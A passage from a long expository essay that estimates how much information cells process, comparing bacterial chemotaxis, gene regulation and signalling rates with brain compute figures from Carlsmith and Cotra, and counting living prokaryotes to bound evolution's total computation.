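Mattingly and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the parts of the process separately. They tracked swimming cells to find out how quickly the concentration around a cell would change in a gradient. They held other cells still in a device that could change the surrounding liquid in about a tenth of a second, and exposed them to ten 10% increases and ten 10% decreases in attractant. Fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ showed how much the two proteins were binding, which depends on CheA's activity.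 The team recorded the responses of 442 cells and the random fluctuations of 262 cells in a constant concentration. They used the signal, the response and the noise to calculate how fast information about the gradient reaches CheA.

The rate came to 0.22 × g² bits per second, where g is the relative change in concentration per millimetre. For the gradients in which the team measured swimming (g between 0.1 and 0.4), this gives 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second. Telling whether the concentration was rising before each tumble would take about one bit per second, so the cells manage with far less information than that.

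The team also derived the fastest speed at which a cell could climb a gradient with a given amount of information:

v_d/v_0 ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D_r)

Here v_d is the average speed up the gradient, v_0 is the swimming speed, I is the information rate and D_r describes how quickly random motion turns the cell. F depends on the pattern of runs and tumbles and was about 0.53 for a typical cell. By this formula, a cell that gets a hundredth of a bit per second can climb the gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed. Real cells reached 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they had.

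The cells therefore use their information well, but they acquire very little of what is available. In the 2025 paper, Mattingly and colleagues repeated the measurements with aspartate at three concentrations and compared the results with a perfect molecule counter. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity held about a hundredth as much useful information as the arriving molecules did, and about a tenth in the best case. Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell. The researchers suggest possible reasons including the need to work across a wide range of concentrations, the mixture of receptors for different chemicals, and the energy that a better sensor might need.

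The loss may matter less to the bacterium than it seems, because the speed at which it climbs a gradient depends on the square root of the information rate. A cell with a hundredth of the information can climb about a tenth as fast. Endres cites earlier work in which large changes in noise altered performance by only a few percent. He also points out that the new result relies mainly on information theory, and that no one has yet tested it independently with detailed simulations of the biochemistry.

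About 1.2e5 molecules per second reach the sensor, while the cell acquires roughly 0.01 bits per second about the gradient. This gap seriously complicates estimates of evolution's computation, because counting every arrival as an operation gives a total seven orders of magnitude higher than counting bits.

### Genes as switches and weighted sums

Chemotaxis works by modifying proteins that the cell already has. Cells can also change which proteins they make, which is slower. The transcription factors that turn genes on and off are themselves encoded by genes, so genes can control one another. Biologists call a set of genes connected this way a gene regulatory network.

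*E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is available and glucose, a sugar it uses first, is not. One protein blocks the lactose genes unless lactose is present. Another helps activate them when glucose is scarce. A simple model gives lactose a weight of +1 and glucose a weight of −1, and turns the genes on if the sum is above 0.5:

| Lactose | Glucose | Weighted sum | Lactose genes |
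|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | Off |
| Present | Absent | 1 | On |
| Absent | Present | −1 | Off |
| Present | Present | 0 | Off |

An artificial neuron does the same calculation, multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and comparing the sum with a threshold. Changing the threshold can change which conditions turn the genes on. If it were −0.5, they would be on in every case except glucose without lactose. Evolution can make this kind of change by altering the DNA that the transcription factors bind to. Unlike in the model, the activity of real genes varies by degrees and rarely falls to zero.

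A network can also store information. For example, two genes may each produce a protein that turns the other gene off. Whichever gene is active keeps the other inactive until a strong enough signal reverses the state. The pair stores one bit, and can hold it much longer than the individual protein molecules last, because the active gene keeps making more.

*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that chemical reactions can, in principle, implement any neural network and compute anything a general-purpose computer can. But a real cell has a limited number of each kind of molecule, and small numbers make its signals noisy.

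### How many bits a gene carries

Biologists measure the effect of this noise with mutual information, which describes how much can be learned about a signal from the activity of the gene it controls. *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation of transcription factor activity* explains that telling two signal strengths apart without error takes at least one bit, and telling four apart takes at least two. A pure on/off switch can carry at most one bit.

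Early fly embryos are convenient for such measurements because the position of each nucleus determines what it should become. The protein Bicoid is concentrated at the front of the embryo and thins out towards the rear. It controls the gene *hunchback*, so a nucleus with more Bicoid makes more Hunchback protein. In *Information flow and optimization in transcriptional control*, Tkačik, Callan and Bialek (2007) analysed measurements from about 11,000 nuclei in nine embryos and found that the Hunchback level carried 1.5 bits of information about the Bicoid level. That is more than the 1 bit an on-off switch could carry, and about 90% of the 1.7 bits that the noise would allow. The same method gave about 3.5 bits for an artificial gene control in *E. coli*, enough for 10 to 12 distinct levels, but nobody knew whether bacteria use that capacity in nature.

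Higher capacities require many more molecules. Doubling the number of molecules typically halves the relative variance that physical noise causes. When noise is low, one more bit requires halving the noise's standard deviation, which takes about four times as many molecules. Three more bits would take about 64 times as many.

Cells can also carry more information by using several genes together. In the fly embryo, four gap genes divide the body into broad regions. Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured how precisely the activity of these genes identifies a nucleus's position along the middle 80% of the embryo.

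| Genes | Information about position (bits) |
|---|---|
| *hunchback* | 2.26 |
| *krüppel* | 1.95 |
| *giant* | 1.84 |
| *knirps* | 1.75 |
| All four together | 4.57 or 4.97, depending on the method |
| Needed to identify every nucleus in the row | 5.9 |

The four single-gene figures add up to 7.8 bits, but together the genes carry only about 5 because some of their information overlaps. This is enough to locate a nucleus to within about 1% of the embryo's length, the same precision with which later features of the body appear. *Finding the last bits of positional information* (2023) traces the remaining shortfall to correlated errors in nuclei some distance apart. Because of these correlations, the activity of the gap genes across the embryo contains more information than each nucleus does separately.

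Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019) calculated the best possible estimate of position from the four gap genes, then used the calculation to predict what would happen in mutant embryos. The predictions were accurate, which suggests that the downstream genes combine their inputs nearly optimally. The embryo has no neurons at this stage.

### Signals inside animal cells

Mammalian cells respond to chemical messages from one another, and most of the signaling pathways measured can carry about one bit of information. In *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011) exposed mouse cells to various concentrations of TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation, and measured how much of a transcription factor called NF-κB had moved into each cell's nucleus after 30 minutes. The response carried at most 0.92 bits, so a single cell's response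 could reliably indicate little more than whether TNF was present. Several other pathways also carried about one bit. The highest capacity was 1.61 bits, in a pathway that helps lay out the two ends of a fly embryo.

A second pathway added little information. TNF also activates another transcription factor, ATF-2. The team measured 1.05 bits for the two responses together, compared with the 1.27 bits expected if they were independent. Both pathways start from the same receptors, so noise there affects both, and no later step can restore the lost information. Adding up NF-κB activity over about ten hours would give a cell no more than about 1.6 bits, because most of the variation is between cells and does not average out within one cell.

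Cheong and colleagues obtained 1.8 bits by averaging the responses of 14 cells, about twice what one cell provides. Multiplying the information in one cell by the number of cells therefore greatly overstates the information the group obtains when all its cells respond to the same signal.

These figures probably miss some information because they come from measurements at a single moment. *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* reports that changes in NF-κB over time carry more information than one snapshot, although they mainly help to tell high concentrations of TNF apart. *Importins promote high-frequency NF-κB oscillations increasing information channel capacity* simulated a message in which each time slot either contained a pulse of TNF or did not. The simulated cells could follow the sequence reliably if the slots were at least 60 minutes long,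 which amounts to one bit per hour.

### Gene networks and neural networks that learn

The resemblance between genes and artificial neurons extends to learning. In a common model of memory, each neuron is either active (+1) or inactive (−1), and becomes active if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The network learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together and weakens it when only one is active. After training, the network can recall a whole pattern from part of it.

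The same equations can describe genes. Suppose an organism does best when genes 1 and 2 are on and gene 3 is off. Hebb's rule would set the weight between genes 1 and 2 to +1 and the weights between gene 3 and the other two to −1. If a disturbance turns gene 2 off, its inputs are (+1 × +1) from gene 1 and (−1 × −1) from gene 3. These add up to 2, so gene 2 turns back on, which restores the pattern.

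Richard Watson and colleagues argued in 2010 that natural selection can have the same effect as Hebb's rule, although genes have no mechanism that applies the rule during a cell's life. Selection favours mutations that make one gene activate another if the organism benefits from having both on together, and mutations that make one repress the other if it benefits from having only one on. Over many generations, the weights change in the same direction as they would under Hebb's rule. A network that has evolved under several alternating conditions could then store a pattern of gene activity for each and recover the right one from a partial signal.

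This is a similarity between two sets of equations. The learning happens in the population over generations, and a living cell uses the weights it inherits. Adding this learning to the work of natural selection in an estimate of evolution's computation would therefore count the same process twice. During its life, the cell adds the calculation of which genes to turn on, and each round usually takes minutes to hours because the cell has to make new proteins.

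### Electrical signals and mazes

Some single cells react much faster by using electricity. *Paramecium*, a pond-dwelling cell covered in thousands of beating hairs, swims forward until it hits something. The contact opens channels in its membrane and changes the voltage, which opens voltage-gated calcium channels and produces a pulse like a neuron's. The incoming calcium makes the hairs beat in reverse, so the cell backs away, turns and swims off in another direction. The neuroscientist Romain Brette calls it a "swimming neuron". It senses contact, produces an electrical signal and moves in response, all within one cell, while an animal normally uses several cells to do this.

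Bacteria also use electrical signals, though much more slowly. In a biofilm, a dense community of bacteria attached to a surface, the outer cells can consume nutrients before they reach the interior. Arthur Prindle and colleagues reported in 2015 that starved cells inside biofilms of *Bacillus subtilis* release potassium ions through channels in their membranes. The potassium changes the voltage of neighbouring cells, which then release their own, so the signal spreads outwards. The signal temporarily reduces the outer cells' ability to take up nutrients, which leaves more for the interior.

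The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* solves a spatial problem without any known electrical code. It is a single giant cell with many nuclei that spreads out as a network of tubes. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues placed it in a maze with food at two exits. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* recounts that the cell withdrew from the dead ends and detours until a single tube followed the shortest route between the exits. A simple feedback can account for this, because tubes that carry more fluid grow wider and tubes that carry less shrink. A short tube between two sources of food carries more fluid than a long one, so eventually only the short one remains. The process takes hours and uses a large part of the cell's body, so we can learn little about how many operations it involves by comparing it with a program that finds the shortest path.

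### Can a single cell learn?

Most biologists accept that single cells can hold some kind of memory, as *E. coli* does for about ten seconds, but they disagree about whether cells can learn the way animals do. The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which a response to a harmless stimulus fades as the stimulus repeats. Associative learning is more demanding. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate at the sound of a bell after repeatedly hearing it with food. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), the prevailing view after the debates of the early twentieth century was that single cells can habituate and change in similar ways but can't learn associations.

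Gershman and colleagues argue for reopening the question and revisit Beatrice Gelber's 1950s experiments on *Paramecium*. Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with edible bacteria into a dish. Later, more trained than untrained cells gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted the cells without any learning. Gershman and colleagues think these criticisms can now be reinterpreted. *Bioluminescence and Photoreception in Unicellular Organisms* goes further and describes Gelber's work as rehabilitated. That seems premature, because rereading an old experiment cannot remove the doubt about its controls as a careful repetition could.

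Later experiments had similar problems. In one, *Paramecium* cells received electric shocks together with a vibration and afterwards avoided the vibration alone for the rest of their lives. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that the experiment did not rule out sensitisation, in which a shocked cell reacts more strongly to any disturbance. Showing association would also require a control group that received the same number of shocks and vibrations at unrelated times and behaved differently.

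De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, simultaneously exposed amoebae to an electric field and a chemical that attracts them. Many of the cells later moved in the field as if the chemical were still there, for about 44 minutes on average. This is some of the more direct evidence for association in a single cell. It would be stronger if other laboratories repeated the experiment and showed what changes inside the amoeba to store the association.

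The latest dispute concerns human cells. People remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they study all at once. *Molecular Determinants of the Spacing Effect* describes experiments that found the same effect in animals ranging from invertebrates to primates. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, looked for it in two laboratory cell lines. They gave the cells pulses of chemicals that activate pathways involved in memory. A reporter gene made the cells produce a light-emitting protein when those pathways turned on a particular type of gene. Four spaced pulses had a stronger and longer-lasting effect than a single pulse of the same total length.

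Kukushkin holds that this is memory in the full sense, and told PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non-brain cells* that it is "literally the same process" as in neurons, with the same evolutionary origin. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) treats the result as part of a wider challenge to the idea that memory requires a nervous system. The experiment shows that the cells respond to the timing of a signal as well as its total amount. But it measured the activity of an engineered gene, and the cells did not have to connect one stimulus with another or change their behaviour. One of the two cell lines comes from neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, so the kidney cells are better evidence that the effect extends beyond the nervous system.

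A small circuit may be enough to produce the spacing effect. For example, if each pulse switches on an inhibitor that fades during the pauses, spaced pulses will have more effect than one long pulse. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, a 2026 paper, proposes minimal genetic circuits for the spacing effect, habituation and sensitisation. This supports Kukushkin's view that such behaviour is widespread, but it also suggests that the behaviour takes little computation. The evidence for memory in cells other than neurons is strong, but the evidence for association comes from a few experiments that had disputed controls or were not repeated enough. Even if single cells can associate two stimuli, none of these experiments suggests that they process information at a rate close to a brain's.

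### How many bits per second?

The table roughly compares the measurements above. The chemotaxis rates come from the formula measured in 2021. The other rates are averages that the original papers don't give, calculated by dividing the reported information by the time it took. The fly embryo rate was calculated by assuming that the pattern takes one to three hours to form.

| Process | Information | Time | Bits per second |
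|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* sensing a gradient | Continuous | Continuous | 0.002 to 0.035 |
| Four gap genes in one nucleus of a fly embryo | About 5 bits | 1 to 3 hours | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| TNF signal, one reading | 0.92 bits | 30 minutes | 0.0005 |
| TNF signal, simulated pulses | 1 bit | 1 hour | 0.0003 |
| TNF signal, added up over time | 1.64 bits | 10 hours | 0.00005 |

The evidence therefore supports about 5e-5 to 4e-2 bits per second for one pathway in one cell. A whole cell has many pathways. *E. coli* has roughly 300 transcription factors, and if each passed on one independent bit every half hour, they would handle about 0.2 bits per second in total. One bit per second is a reasonable high estimate for a bacterium, but nobody has measured the rate for a whole cell, and the overlap between the gap genes suggests that adding up the pathways gives too high a figure.

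Bits per second are also an incomplete measure of computation. The lactose genes combine two inputs into one output, so the output carries less information than the inputs, although combining them is the useful computation. *Computation capacities of a broad class of signaling networks are higher than their communication capacities* shows formally that a network's capacity to compute exceeds its capacity to communicate whenever different inputs can produce the same output.

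Most of these processes are much slower than neurons. A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, and some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on timing differences of a few milliseconds. CheA takes about 50 milliseconds to respond to a change in attractant, and methylation takes about ten seconds to adjust. NF-κB takes 30 minutes to reach its peak in the nucleus, nearly two million times as long as a neuron's pulse. If a neuron fired ten times a second and each pulse carried one bit, it would send 10 bits per second, about 300 to 200,000 times as many as the pathways in the table. *Paramecium* is an exception because its electrical pulses are nearly as fast as a neuron's, but most cells other than neurons rely on chemical reactions and the production of new proteins.

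## How could a cell's processing be converted into FLOP?

Cells don't literally perform floating-point operations, so estimating a cell's processing rate in FLOP/s requires a rule for converting chemistry into arithmetic. One rule counts the operations needed to run a program that responds as the cell does, another counts the cell's molecular events, and a third counts the operations needed to simulate its molecules. For one bacterium, these rules give estimates from about 1e3 to 1e17 FLOP/s, or more if the simulation is very detailed.

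The measured rates in bits per second don't determine how many FLOP a cell's processing takes, because a short message can take any amount of work to process. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), an Open Philanthropy report that Cotra drew on, gives the example of RSA-240, a number that fits in about 800 bits. Finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of one processor core working for 900 years. Bacteria presumably don't process their inputs so intensively, but a low bit rate alone doesn't prove that.

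### When does a physical process count as computation?

Under the simple mapping account, as *Physical Computing* (2022) calls it, a physical system computes when its states and the changes between them correspond to those of a computation. This is very permissive, because a system with enough moving parts goes through so many states that someone could match them, after the fact, to almost any computation.

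Counting every physical change as an operation causes the same problem. Neighbouring water molecules rearrange their bonds roughly once every trillionth of a second, and a teaspoon of water contains about 1.7e23 molecules. At one operation per rearrangement, the teaspoon of water would perform about 1e35 operations per second, ten billion times Cotra's figure for all the world's nervous systems. This method would also count about as many operations in a dead bacterium as in a living one.

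Horsman, Stepney and colleagues proposed a stricter condition in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013). They define physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To add 1 and 2, for example, a user encodes the numbers as voltages, lets a circuit run, and decodes the final voltages as 3. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) explains that the physical result only has to match the abstract one closely enough. This tolerance matters for cells because their signals are noisy.

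A bacterium has no user to encode and decode anything. Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, argue that the bacterium itself can fill this role, because it represents information in arbitrary signal molecules and uses them to improve its food supply. Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, develop the same example to show that the representing entity need not be a human brain.

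The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a different account in *Physical Computation* (2015), one that doesn't require a user. On this account, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to transform inputs by a rule that doesn't depend on the material carrying it out. Piccinini also set out six requirements for any theory of physical computation. *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory* (2018) found that Horsman and colleagues' theory did not clearly meet some of them, and proposed a modified version that does.

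The dispute is unresolved, but both approaches lead to the same conclusion about cells. In chemotaxis, the protein CheY carries a message from the receptors to the motors, and a different molecule could carry the same message. An enzyme that digests lactose can't be replaced in this way, because the cell needs the sugar the enzyme releases. There is therefore a good case for counting signalling as computation, a weak case for counting digestion, and no case for counting the random motion of water molecules.

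### Functional emulation of one bacterium

Functional emulation means reproducing how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, without simulating its molecules. A small model of chemotaxis in *E. coli* needs one input, the attractant concentration, and four variables: CheA's activity, the methylation level, the amount of CheY carrying phosphate, and the direction the motors turn. The FLOP counts below are rough estimates that count each logarithm or exponential as ten FLOP.

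| Calculation | FLOP per update |
|---|---|
| CheA's activity, from attractant and methylation | 40 |
| Random noise in that activity | 20 |
| Methylation level | 5 |
| CheY carrying phosphate | 5 |
| Whether the motors change direction | 30 |
| Total | 100 |

CheA responds within about 50 milliseconds, so 100 updates a second are enough to follow it. At 100 FLOP per update, the model takes 100 × 100 = 1e4 FLOP/s. In shallow gradients, the response is nearly proportional to the change in concentration, so a simpler model can replace the logarithms and exponentials with a few multiplications. Since a run lasts about a second, ten updates a second might be enough to reproduce the swimming. At ten FLOP per update, the simpler model needs 100 FLOP/s.

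Gene regulation adds more variables, but they change slowly. *E. coli* has about 4,300 genes. If the program calculates each gene's activity as a weighted sum of a few transcription factors with a threshold, at 20 FLOP per gene, one update of the whole network takes 8.6e4 FLOP. New proteins take minutes to accumulate, so one update per minute is reasonable, which requires about 1,400 FLOP/s. Signalling and gene regulation together therefore require between 1e3 and 1e4 FLOP/s.

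Nobody has checked that a program of this size would behave like a real bacterium in every situation. Nobody has checked this kind of match for animals with few neurons either. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

### Counting molecular events

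Another approach is to count the steps in which a cell copies or reads its genes. Suppose an *E. coli* cell divides once an hour. It has to copy both strands of a genome of 4.6 million letters, or about 2,600 nucleotides (the units of DNA) per second. It also has to make roughly 3 million proteins of about 300 amino acids each, or 250,000 amino acids per second. If 2,000 of its RNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy genes into RNA, are each working at 50 letters per second, they add another 100,000 steps per second. The total is about 350,000 steps per second. Most of these inputs are round textbook values, and a starving cell would perform far fewer steps.

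The best-known count of this kind, from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015), gives a much higher figure. The paper describes the living world as a supercomputer and measures its speed in Nucleotide Operations Per Second, by analogy with FLOP/s. It assumes all DNA is being copied into RNA at once and multiplies the number of bases, or DNA letters, by 30 per second. For an average bacterium-like cell, with 3.2 million bases, this gives about 1e8 operations per second.

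Landenmark and colleagues acknowledge that cells do not read all their DNA at once, and cite an estimate that *E. coli* growing at body temperature reads about 25% of its potential genes. A bigger problem is that the calculation multiplies 30 bases per second, the speed of one polymerase, by the number of bases instead of the number of polymerases. This implies a separate polymerase starting at every base, or 3.2 million in one small cell. With 2,000 polymerases, the rate falls by a factor of about 1,000.

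Even a correct count of a cell's molecular events is hard to convert into FLOP. Adding an amino acid to a protein selects one of 20 options, but there is no reason to treat that as equivalent to one multiplication. A well-fed cell that grows twice as fast also adds amino acids twice as fast, although it may be making no more decisions. Most of these events copy or carry out instructions that the cell already has.

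Enzymes add chemical marks to chromatin, the complex of DNA and proteins in cells with a nucleus, and other proteins later read those marks. *Chromatin Computation* (2012) calculates that each human cell has at least 80 megabytes of chromatin that enzymes can write to. Adding and reading marks is more like running a program than making protein is, because a mark can change what the cell does next. Bacteria package their DNA differently, so the figure does not apply to them.

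### Simulating the molecules

The conversion that gives the highest FLOP estimate counts the computation needed to simulate a cell physically. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes the goal of such simulation as a whole-cell model, which simulates how the state of an entire cell changes over time according to its chemical and physical interactions. *Mathematical and computational modeling of biosystems at different levels of organization* places the 2012 model by Karr and colleagues in a line of "electronic cells" that began with Masaru Tomita's work in the late 1990s.

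Recent models simulate JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 493 genes. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, an earlier model by Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group tracked the cell's chemical concentrations and reactions over a cell cycle and generally reproduced experimental findings. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole cycle in three dimensions, including growth and division.

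Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that 50 simulations of the 105-minute cycle took 15,000 hours of work by graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. This makes it possible to work out a rate:

1. Each simulated cycle used 300 GPU-hours, or about 1.1e6 GPU-seconds.
2. If the chips were Nvidia A100s, each could perform about 2e13 FLOP/s, so a cycle took at most 2e19 FLOP.
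3. The cycle lasts 6,300 seconds in the living cell, so simulating it in real time would require about 3e15 FLOP/s.

The actual number of operations was probably several times lower, because programs rarely use a GPU's full capacity. But JCVI-syn3A is only about 400 nanometres across, with roughly a thirtieth of the volume of *E. coli*. If the computation required grows in proportion to volume, a similar simulation of *E. coli* would need about 1e17 FLOP/s.

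This level of detail is a practical compromise. The center notes that the model does not yet include every molecular interaction. The 3D model in *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* divides the DNA into about 54,000 particles of ten letters each. At 1,000 letters per particle, the chromosome would need about 540.

Researchers are already working on finer models. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build a molecular dynamics model of JCVI-syn3A. Molecular dynamics calculates the forces between particles and moves them in tiny time steps. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* presents a version with half the cell's diameter, containing 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. If a full-size model had 5e8 particles and needed 1,000 FLOP per particle for each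 20-femtosecond step, running it in real time would take 2.5e25 FLOP/s, more than twice what Cotra allows for all nervous systems on Earth combined. Simulating the electrons would take even more.

The next table gives the results for one *E. coli* cell. All the figures are rough calculations from the inputs above.

| Conversion | Operations or events per second |
|---|---|
| Functional emulation | 1e3 to 1e4 |
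| Nucleotides and amino acids joined | 3.5e5 |
| Every base multiplied by polymerase speed, as Landenmark and colleagues do | 1e8 |
| Simulation at the detail of the 2026 whole-cell model | 1e17 |
| Molecular dynamics | 1e27 |

Functional emulation and the 2026 model differ by 13 to 14 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's range for the number of nematodes spans only two. The choice of conversion can therefore affect the result far more than uncertainty about how many organisms were alive.

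### How Carlsmith counts neurons

Estimates for the brain vary just as widely. Carlsmith cites Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures, which range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. He narrows the range by estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, whether or not the computer works as the brain does.

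He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel has no clear answer. A builder can still work out a number that would be enough to do the same job, although fewer might also be enough.

Carlsmith's main method estimates the FLOP/s needed for each mechanism that seems to matter for the brain's tasks. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes an amount in the same range if fairly simple models are adequate. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 1e21.

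Slower processes in neurons resemble signalling in other cells. Neurons release peptides that spread to whole groups of cells, but releasing one packet takes several hundred electrical pulses, and the effects tend to start slowly. Neurons also switch genes on and off as they learn, but neuroscientists consider a response within minutes rapid. Carlsmith expects such processes to add little to the FLOP total because they are slower, less precise or less frequent than signals at synapses. For learning as a whole, including changes that depend on genes, he allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic signal.

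Carlsmith notes that slow processes could still take a lot of compute, because a rare change may depend on variables that a program has to update often, and because there may be very many slow processes. He cites a 2014 estimate by Bhalla that chemical reactions perform about 1e6 "computations per second" in each neuron. If each computation took one FLOP, 1e11 neurons would take 1e17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for signals at synapses.

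Glia, the brain's other cells, are the closest comparison for cells elsewhere in the body. They are about as numerous as neurons, and some respond to signals and influence behaviour. Carlsmith calculates that if each took as many FLOP to model as a neuron, the total would rise by less than a factor of two. He doubts they do that much processing, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell in the brain uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

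### Applying the same rule to cells and brains

Cotra's neural tally also counts the compute needed to reproduce a nervous system's function. She assigns 1e15 FLOP/s to a human brain, the same as Carlsmith's best guess, and 1e4 to a nematode. Adding the compute needed to physically simulate bacteria would therefore mix two kinds of quantity. At 1e17 FLOP/s, one *E. coli* cell would count as much as 100 human brains.

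Simulating everything physically would be consistent, but it would mostly measure how much living matter there is. A human brain has about 1e15 times the volume of an *E. coli* cell, so simulating it at the detail of the 2026 model would take around 1e32 FLOP/s. Simulating a litre of bacteria would take about as many FLOP/s as simulating a litre of brain. Measuring information processing requires functional emulation for both.

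The estimate also depends on how detailed the emulation is. Dividing Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s among 1e11 neurons gives about 1e4 FLOP/s for a human neuron. The more detailed chemotaxis model needs as much as that, or as much as Cotra's entire worm, because it recalculates every variable 100 times a second. Cotra allows only about one operation per synapse per second. If we suppose, similarly, that each of a bacterium's 4,300 genes has two regulatory connections and each connection needs one operation per minute, the total is about 140 FLOP/s. Chemotaxis adds little when counted this way, so 1e2 FLOP/s is a fair low estimate for a bacterium and 1e4 a fair high one.

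The same rule also requires counting gene regulation inside animals. Carlsmith can neglect it in the human brain because each neuron has thousands of synapses, but a neuron in *C. elegans* has only about 25. The worm has roughly 1,000 body cells and 20,000 genes. At 20 FLOP per gene per minute, its gene regulation would take about 7e6 FLOP/s, or 700 times what Cotra allows for its nervous system. This estimate is probably too high, because many genes in an adult cell stay at the same level of expression for hours and a program could skip them. It still supports Cotra's suspicion about the computation needed to simulate DNA in such small animals.

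### Does selection act on more than signalling?

Natural selection favours cells that survive and reproduce, and signalling is only part of how they do it. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* sorts the 452 protein-coding genes of JCVI-syn3A by function. Of these, 143 are for metabolism and nutrient transport, 212 are for copying and expressing genetic information, and 6 are for processes such as cell division. The functions of the other 91 are unclear. Very few of the genes seem to control how the cell responds to its surroundings. A program that emulated only a cell's signalling would not show which of two mutants grows faster.

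This is a good objection to treating the low figure as the computation needed to rerun evolution. It is a weaker reason to use physical simulation only for bacteria, because selection also acts on a worm's gut and muscles, which the neural tally omits.

A program could also emulate the rest of the cell functionally. If it tracked 1e4 kinds of molecule and used 100 FLOP per second on each, it would need 1e6 FLOP/s, which is at least 100 times as much as signalling needs but 11 orders of magnitude less than the physical simulation. Existing models suggest that much of metabolism takes fairly little computation to model. *Enhancing genome-scale metabolic models with kinetic data* describes loading and analysing a model of *E. coli*'s metabolism in less than a minute on a four-core processor, although the analysis finds a steady state and does not follow the cell from second to second.

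Mutations are harder to handle. An emulation takes the speed of each enzyme as given, but a mutation can change that speed, and predicting the new value may require detailed chemistry. *E. coli* acquires roughly one mutation per thousand divisions. If predicting the effect of each mutation took 1e15 FLOP, a cell that divided every hour would need an average of 3e8 FLOP/s for mutations, far more than for everything else in the emulation.

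In a large population, however, the same mutations recur. The *E. coli* genome allows only about 14 million single-letter changes, so a program could calculate the effect of each one once and look it up afterwards. It could not do this for every combination of mutations, because there are far too many to list and the mutations' effects can depend on one another. The FLOP needed to evaluate combinations depends on how often the program could predict a combined effect from the separate ones.

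## What totals do counts of cells and operations give?

Counting cells gives a far larger total than the 1e41 FLOP Cotra allows for all nervous systems. If 1e30 bacteria were alive throughout the three billion years before neurons, and emulating the signalling and gene regulation of each one takes 1e2 to 1e4 FLOP/s, the total is 1e49 to 1e51 FLOP, which is 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more. There may have been far fewer active cells for much of that time, but even severe corrections for this leave a large gap. Researchers have also counted letters of DNA, messages between cells, chemical bonds and atoms, getting totals from 1e41 to 1e60 over the history of life. Much of that spread comes from the choice of unit.

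### How many cells are alive today

Nearly all living cells are prokaryotes, the bacteria and archaea, which have no nucleus. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998) estimated in *Prokaryotes* that 4e30 to 6e30 are alive at any time. They placed most of these underground, including 3.5e30 beneath the seabed.

Later estimates are lower. In 2019 the microbiologists Flemming and Wuertz arrived at 1.2e30 cells, and *On the Pathogenicity of the Oral Biofilm* gives their figures for the five largest habitats:

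| Habitat | Prokaryotic cells |
|---|---|
| Deep below the seabed | 4e29 |
| Deep below the continents | 3e29 |
| Soil | 3e29 |
| Ocean water | 1e29 |
| Upper ocean sediment | 5e28 |

Most of the reduction since 1998 comes from below the seabed. *Paleo-Rock-Hosted Life on Earth and the Search on Mars* reports a separate estimate by Magnabosco and colleagues of 7e29 to 11e29 underground cells in total, which agrees reasonably well with the first two rows.

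*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) measured abundance by mass instead of counting cells. It put bacteria at about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly deep underground, according to BioNumbers' *Total bacteria biomass on Earth*. Whitman and colleagues had estimated 350 to 550 billion tonnes for all prokaryotes. The newer figure could still be wrong by a factor of about nine, compared with 1.2 for plants, according to Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*. About 1e30 cells is therefore a fair estimate for today, to within an order of magnitude.

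### The break-even rate

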